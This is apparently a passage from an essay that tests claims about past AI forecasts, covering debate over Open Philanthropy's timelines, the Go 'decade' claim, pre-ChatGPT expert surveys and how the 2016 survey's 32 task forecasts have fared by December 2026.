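The claim about risk is less well supported. In 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether AI would take over, which he defined as giving odds under 10% or over 90%. Yudkowsky had said that only views from before ChatGPT counted. One commenter at first set Karnofsky's statement aside because the quoted version was from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, but others traced it to a post from that August.

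At Open Philanthropy, the leaders' view influenced grants more than the staff average did. In *Three key issues I've changed my mind about* (2016), Karnofsky explained that the organisation had deliberately given major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers when choosing causes and grants.

The published reports are the easiest evidence to find, so readers are most likely to treat them as the organisation's official position. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the view that would decide whether MIRI got funding. If so, the reports were more than two employees' opinions. Karnofsky also wrote his own summary of Cotra's report, as Scott Alexander mentions in *Biological Anchors*, a long review of the report. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, had instead seen the reports as earnest attempts to work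 something out and let others criticise the reasoning.

Spending is the hardest of the four to interpret, since a funder can sensibly plan for something it considers unlikely. Suppose a funder gives early AI a 10% chance, and a grant would do nine times as much good if AI came early as if it came late. The two cases then contribute equally to the grant's expected value (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). With any larger advantage, most of that value comes from a scenario the funder thinks is unlikely. Shlegeris accepted that grants aimed at early AI were compatible with all the relevant staff expecting AI to be more than 30 years away. Open Philanthropy had also argued for "worldview diversification", or dividing money among several plausible outlooks, which makes it even harder to infer a belief from a grant.

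Two statements from the time show that the possibility of early AI affected Open Philanthropy's plans, but that dates still mattered. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI risk programme, said in a talk that it was taking up a lot of senior staff time, though he did not tie this to any particular date (Dewey 2017). Cotra (2021), in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session held that February, wrote that a median of 2032 instead of 2050 would change Open Philanthropy's priorities. She added that it was working on projects that "could convince us" of much shorter timelines, so staff can't all have been convinced already.

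By the end of the thread, Yudkowsky and Shlegeris were mostly arguing about whether Open Philanthropy's influence was harmful, rather than what it had believed. They could have agreed on every forecast anyone there had made and still disagreed about that. Yudkowsky had compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that the ship will go down within a week, which makes everyone else less likely to run for the lifeboats. Shlegeris replied that this passenger was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink sooner. The commenter titotal added that nobody could yet call the forecasts "bad", since neither AGI nor the ruin had happened.

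Some factual questions also went unanswered in the thread. Nobody checked what share of the grants was aimed at early AI, or produced a record of what staff had told MIRI. The former CHAI researcher admitted that grantees might have conformed to Open Philanthropy's views despite its efforts to prevent this.

### Ranking evidence by date

Evidence of a past belief is generally better the sooner it was recorded. Dated documents such as Karnofsky's 2021 post are the best evidence, because they give the forecast in the person's own words and later events can't change them. Bets and registered forecasts come next, followed by notes and private records from the time, and then by later memory.

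Bets are weaker evidence than clear written forecasts because people make them for various reasons. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. One commenter combined this with a tweet from December 2022 to argue that Yudkowsky's median had been 2028–2030. But the commenter admitted that Yudkowsky had at the time called the bet not very serious, and Yudkowsky said that his answer to Cotra had really been that nobody knew. An essay he wrote in December 2021 is a better guide, because in it he acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050.

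Private records can be more useful than their place in the ranking suggests. A published document from the time is protected from hindsight bias, but people who hide a belief because of social pressure will hide it there too. People drew Ord's curves at the time and without an audience, so the curves largely avoid both problems. Their main weakness is that outsiders have to trust Ord to report them correctly.

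Remembered claims can still help researchers find documents. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AI a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another commenter found the report of the tournament he seemed to have in mind. It listed 2025 as the superforecasters' 5th-percentile year, which implies a chance of at least 5%.

Someone who replied to the account of the confidential talk in 2018 wished people would more often publish hashes of beliefs they couldn't share. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Nobody can work out a well-disguised text from its hash, but once the author reveals the text, anyone can check that it produces the same code. If Open Philanthropy's staff had each published a hash of their private forecast in 2020, they could have revealed the forecasts in 2025 and proved that they hadn't changed them. They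 would also have needed a rule that everyone eventually reveal every forecast, because otherwise someone could publish hashes of ten forecasts with different dates and reveal only the most accurate one.

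## Two claims about recent consensus, tested

Two popular stories about recent surprises in AI rely on memories of what experts used to think. In the first, experts agreed until 2016 that a computer would need another decade to beat the best players of the board game Go. In the second, experts agreed until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 that human-level AI was many decades away, and nobody foresaw how quickly the field would move.

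### "At least a decade" for Go

The first claim, stated in full, is that in September 2015 at least 75% of the people who worked on game-playing programs expected no computer to beat the best Go players before about 2025. The following month AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* also records a win over the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Whichever match we count, anyone who expected to wait until 2025 was wrong by about eight years or more.

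DeepMind did much to spread the claim. In the Nature paper that announced AlphaGo, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described the program's win as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". In a blog post from the same week, *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) attributed the forecast to "experts" but named none.

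The Nature paper cites three works for this claim: a survey of computer games by Jonathan Schaeffer (2000), a review of computer Go by Martin Müller (2002), and an article by Alan Levinovitz in Wired (2014). The first two are too old to show what anyone thought in 2015. If Schaeffer and Müller did predict a wait of at least ten years, they were right.

The remaining source is Wired, where Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom said "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. Others soon dropped the caveat. Big Think, summarising the article, reported that experts predicted at least ten years, but Coulom was only one expert and had given a rough guess, not a minimum. If ten years was his median, he thought there was about an even chance of a win sooner than that. People who repeated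 "a decade" in 2016 also moved his date from 2024 to 2026.

### Other forecasts about Go

Just before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Brundage (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that he knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on computer Go, though he gave two examples of people who had expected success fairly soon. More forecasts survive in mailing lists and forums, including *Computers and games* (Finney, 1997); a message by the computer scientist Bob Hearn; and a poll of Go players, *when do you think computers 9 dan?* (phillip1882, 2015). In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, David Levy admitted after the Fan Hui match that he had been telling people to expect success in 2035. Levy had experience with such forecasts, having won a 1968 bet with John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years.

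| Who | Date of forecast | When a computer would win |
|---|---|---|
| Players of an online betting game, in Finney | 1997 | About a 60% chance before 2020 |
| Hearn | 2008–2009 | About 2018 by intuition, 2040 by calculation |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, in Brundage | 2011 | 2015 |
| Coulom, in Wired | 2014 | Perhaps 2024 |
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* | 2014 | About 2024, if programs kept improving at the same rate |
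| Michael Bowling, in Brundage | Early 2015 | 2020 at the latest |
| 21 Go players, in phillip1882 | June–October 2015 | 2025 (median) |
| Levy, in HuffPost UK | Before 2016 | About 2035 |

Four of these people worked on game-playing programs and made or still held their forecasts in the five years before the match. Coulom and Levy expected to wait ten years or more, while Yamashita and Bowling expected five at most. These four disagreed, and four people would be too few to establish a consensus even if they had agreed.

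The players' poll looks more favourable to the claim. Three people voted for 2020, eight for 2025, six for 2030 and four for 2035 or later, so 86% chose 2025 or later. But someone who expected a win in 2023 would have had to choose 2025 as the nearest option, and only 48% chose a later one. The voters were also members of a Go forum, not AI experts.

Computer scientists in other specialities may have been more pessimistic. At a 2012 meeting for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, a moderator asked an audience that included many Turing Award winners to raise their hands for the number of years a computer would need. Only one person chose fewer than ten. But many never raised a hand, and some seem to have taken "ten years" to mean "within ten years".

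The record of Go programs did not clearly support an estimate of a decade either. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap. According to computer-go.info, the program MoGo beat a strong professional in 2008 with a handicap of nine stones. By July 2015, participants in phillip1882's thread agreed that programs had beaten professionals with four stones but not with three. The handicap had fallen by five stones in about seven years, and at that rate the remaining four would have gone by about 2021.

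Extrapolation could also mislead. Hearn reasoned that doubling MoGo's computing power was worth about half a stone, so each stone needed four times the power. If computing power doubled every two years, a stone would take four years, and the remaining eight would take 32. He noted that this calculation assumed nobody would improve the method, and that 32 years seemed far too long compared with his own guess of ten, which proved much closer to the truth.

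Most of these forecasters probably also assumed that small teams would keep working with modest computers. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo and tested it on up to 280 graphics processors, far more than Brundage could find behind any earlier Go program. Levy said he had not foreseen that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would take on the game. A forecast of ten years at the usual level of effort might have been reasonable, but we can't test it because the effort increased.

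The claim that experts agreed it would take another decade is therefore unsupported. The evidence does show that in 2014 and 2015 some well-informed people, including a programmer who had written one of the best programs, expected it to take about ten years or longer, while others expected five or fewer. Nobody surveyed the field, so those expecting the longer wait may have been a majority. But the published claim rests on three citations, and the only recent one traces back to one programmer, who did not like to make predictions.

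### "Many decades away" before ChatGPT

The moderate form of the second claim is that in the summer of 2022, at least 75% of AI researchers thought human-level AI would probably not arrive before 2050. The extreme form is that nobody expected rapid progress, which a few counterexamples are enough to refute.

AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey a few months before ChatGPT came out. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060. This is only an average, but it limits how many respondents can have held each view. If people give an event an average chance of 10%, at most 20% of them can have given it 50% or more, because that many people answering 50% would bring the average to 10% even if everyone else said 0%.

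The combined forecast for full automation of labour reached 10% in 2050, so at least 80% of those who answered that question must have thought it less likely than not by then, which is enough for a consensus. For HLMI, the average chance by 2050 was about 37%, so the share who thought it at least 50% likely could have been anywhere from zero to 74%. The moderate claim therefore holds, at least among respondents, if human-level AI means full automation of labour, but remains open if it means HLMI.

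Earlier surveys are just as mixed. In Etzioni's 2016 poll, 92.5% of respondents said superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come, though that is a harder milestone than human-level AI. Zhang and colleagues found that the combined forecast for human-level AI was later than 2030 in all 19 surveys they knew of.

Yet many of the same researchers gave early dates a substantial chance. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, so about half of them put the chance by then at 10% or more. Half of the most-cited authors put the chance by 2024 at 10% or more. In 2016 the combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and *AI Timelines*, a 2021 post by Holden Karnofsky, put the chance by 2036 at about 20%. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance of human-level AI within twenty years can't fairly be said to have ruled it out.

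### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on expert opinion

Karnofsky's post is especially useful because he described expert opinion a year before ChatGPT. He wrote that his own forecasts, which included more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, "do not contradict any particular expert consensus". He also wrote that they lacked the support of a robust consensus like the one for acting on climate change. He thought that no field of experts studied the question, and he saw some signs that AI researchers were not thinking very hard about it.

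Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, so he had an interest in the matter, but his statement about the 10% figure fits the evidence. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the combined forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour had both reached 10% by 2036. His 50% chance by 2060 is harder to defend. It matches the survey's date for HLMI but, as he acknowledged, not the answers to the differently phrased question about full automation of labour.

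Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in October 2017 that such a consensus would be worth little anyway. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* says that a fire alarm is useful because it lets everyone know at once that leaving the building is socially acceptable. He expected no event in AI to do the same, and thought researchers could go on saying human-level AI was decades away until shortly before it arrived. As evidence, he recalled asking a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, a couple of them gave tentative answers.

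This is one man's account of one panel, and a panelist could hesitate over a two-year forecast and still be sure about the next thirty years. The essay is better evidence about Yudkowsky, who plainly thought in 2017 that AI might come without much warning. ChatGPT was later something of an alarm, since researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved much earlier in the next survey, but they still disagreed.

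Other people had put early dates in writing, including most of the Oxford researchers whose curves Toby Ord collected in 2017. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, describes a larger group, the users of the forecasting website Metaculus. One popular question there is about an AI that can pass a university entrance exam, play video games and hold a convincing conversation. The users' predicted date fell from 2055 to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 came out in 2020, then rose again. It dropped sharply around April 2022, when Google published results from a larger model, and hardly changed in response to ChatGPT. These users chose to spend time on such questions, so they don't represent AI researchers, but they had moved their date seven months before the supposed surprise.

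### Forecasts of 32 tasks

The 2016 survey also asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Many of these forecasts can now be checked, unlike forecasts of human-level AI. Alexander compared the median answers with events up to June 2023 and found that researchers had expected six tasks too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside the range they had given. AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, though researchers had been 90% sure it would have by then.

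Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had scored the same forecasts in February 2023. It judged that AI had achieved 10 tasks, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. It also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened (1 if the task was done, 0 if not), so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

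These results suggest that researchers in 2016 judged the general pace of progress well but knew much less about which tasks AI would master first. Giving every task the same 30% chance would have scored about 0.215, almost exactly the researchers' score. Their ordering had some value, since randomly swapping their dates gave a worse score of 0.31. The scorer also tended to round probabilities down, which probably made the forecasts look a little worse than they were. Still, AI turned out to be better than the researchers expected at writing and programming, and worse at games and robotics.

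Respondents in the summer of 2022 did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine tasks came sooner than they expected, and they had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. An AI had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. Perhaps they assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done. That can't explain their forecasts for the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months later, which their median forecasts put between four and ten years away.

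Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable and give the same one whenever they are asked. A researcher who always says "seven years" about school essays would seem very accurate if asked in 2016 and very inaccurate if asked in 2022. The evidence partly supports him. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, half the six-year shift that a fixed wait would produce.

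### When a task counts as done

Alexander and Rethink Priorities reached almost the same total but disagreed about the best-known example, writing a history essay that would get high grades at secondary school. Alexander counted it as achieved in 2023, but Rethink Priorities did not, partly because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays less than half marks.

The choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of outcome. Alexander called the essay forecast exactly right because the median answer was seven years, or 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* instead gives the combined forecast of 9.6 years, or 2026. By that measure, AI reached the essay milestone about three years early.

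Small differences in wording can also reverse a score. The survey asked about beating "the best" players of the strategy game StarCraft 2. Rethink Priorities first marked this as done, then changed its score because AI had beaten many professionals but not clearly the very best. Another task was to write a sorting program from a description and a few examples, and scorers disagreed about whether a model passes if it has already seen such programs in training. Alexander was also inconsistent on two tasks, transcribing speech and re-filming a scene from a new angle, which he marked as achieved when he scored the 2016 answers but not when he scored the 2022 ones.

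The survey asked when these tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to, not when anyone would actually do them. A company that could build a champion Angry Birds player may choose not to. Scores based on public achievements therefore make AI progress look slower than it would under the survey's definition, by an unknown amount.

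### The scores in December 2026

The biggest change since 2023 has been in mathematics. The table gives the 2016 dates from both the published paper and Alexander, and the 2022 dates from Alexander.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| History essay with high grades | 2023 or 2026 | 2025 | Done, by 2023 in Alexander's view |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 or 2051 | 2027 | Almost certainly done by 2026 |
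| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | About 2060 or 2066 | 2037 | Done in 2026, unless AI must also choose the theorems |

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 was far beyond the standard of an ordinary paper in a top journal. In December, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). Such results are no longer rare. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on a single day in October (*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026). The survey's full wording also required AI to come up with the theorems, and people had posed both of these problems. Even if we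 wait for a clear case of AI doing that, the 2016 researchers' forecast will still have been decades too late.

Only 31 people answered that question in 2016, so their date was never very reliable. It also changed before ChatGPT was released. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for research mathematics came forward by 29 years and the date for the Putnam by 24. Respondents in 2022 were still about a decade too late on research mathematics, but they had clearly noticed that AI was making progress.

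Alexander counted 11 tasks for the 2016 forecasts, and the two mathematics tasks bring the total to at least 13 of 32. The true figure is probably higher, because translation and reading aloud, which he still considered unfinished, have improved a great deal since. The combined forecasts in 2016 had put 20 of the tasks within ten years. Some of the others on that list, such as assembling any Lego set, depend on robots, and the researchers may well have expected too much progress there.

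The claim that nobody foresaw rapid progress is false. In a 2016 survey, hundreds of researchers said that AI would probably manage most of a long and varied list of tasks within ten years, and several people had written down early dates for human-level AI. The claim that experts agreed human-level AI was many decades away is unsupported as it stands, because it depends on which definition they had in mind. A defensible version is that in mid-2022 at least 80% of surveyed researchers doubted that machines would be able to do every job by 2050, and the typical respondent thought that what ChatGPT did that November was still years away.
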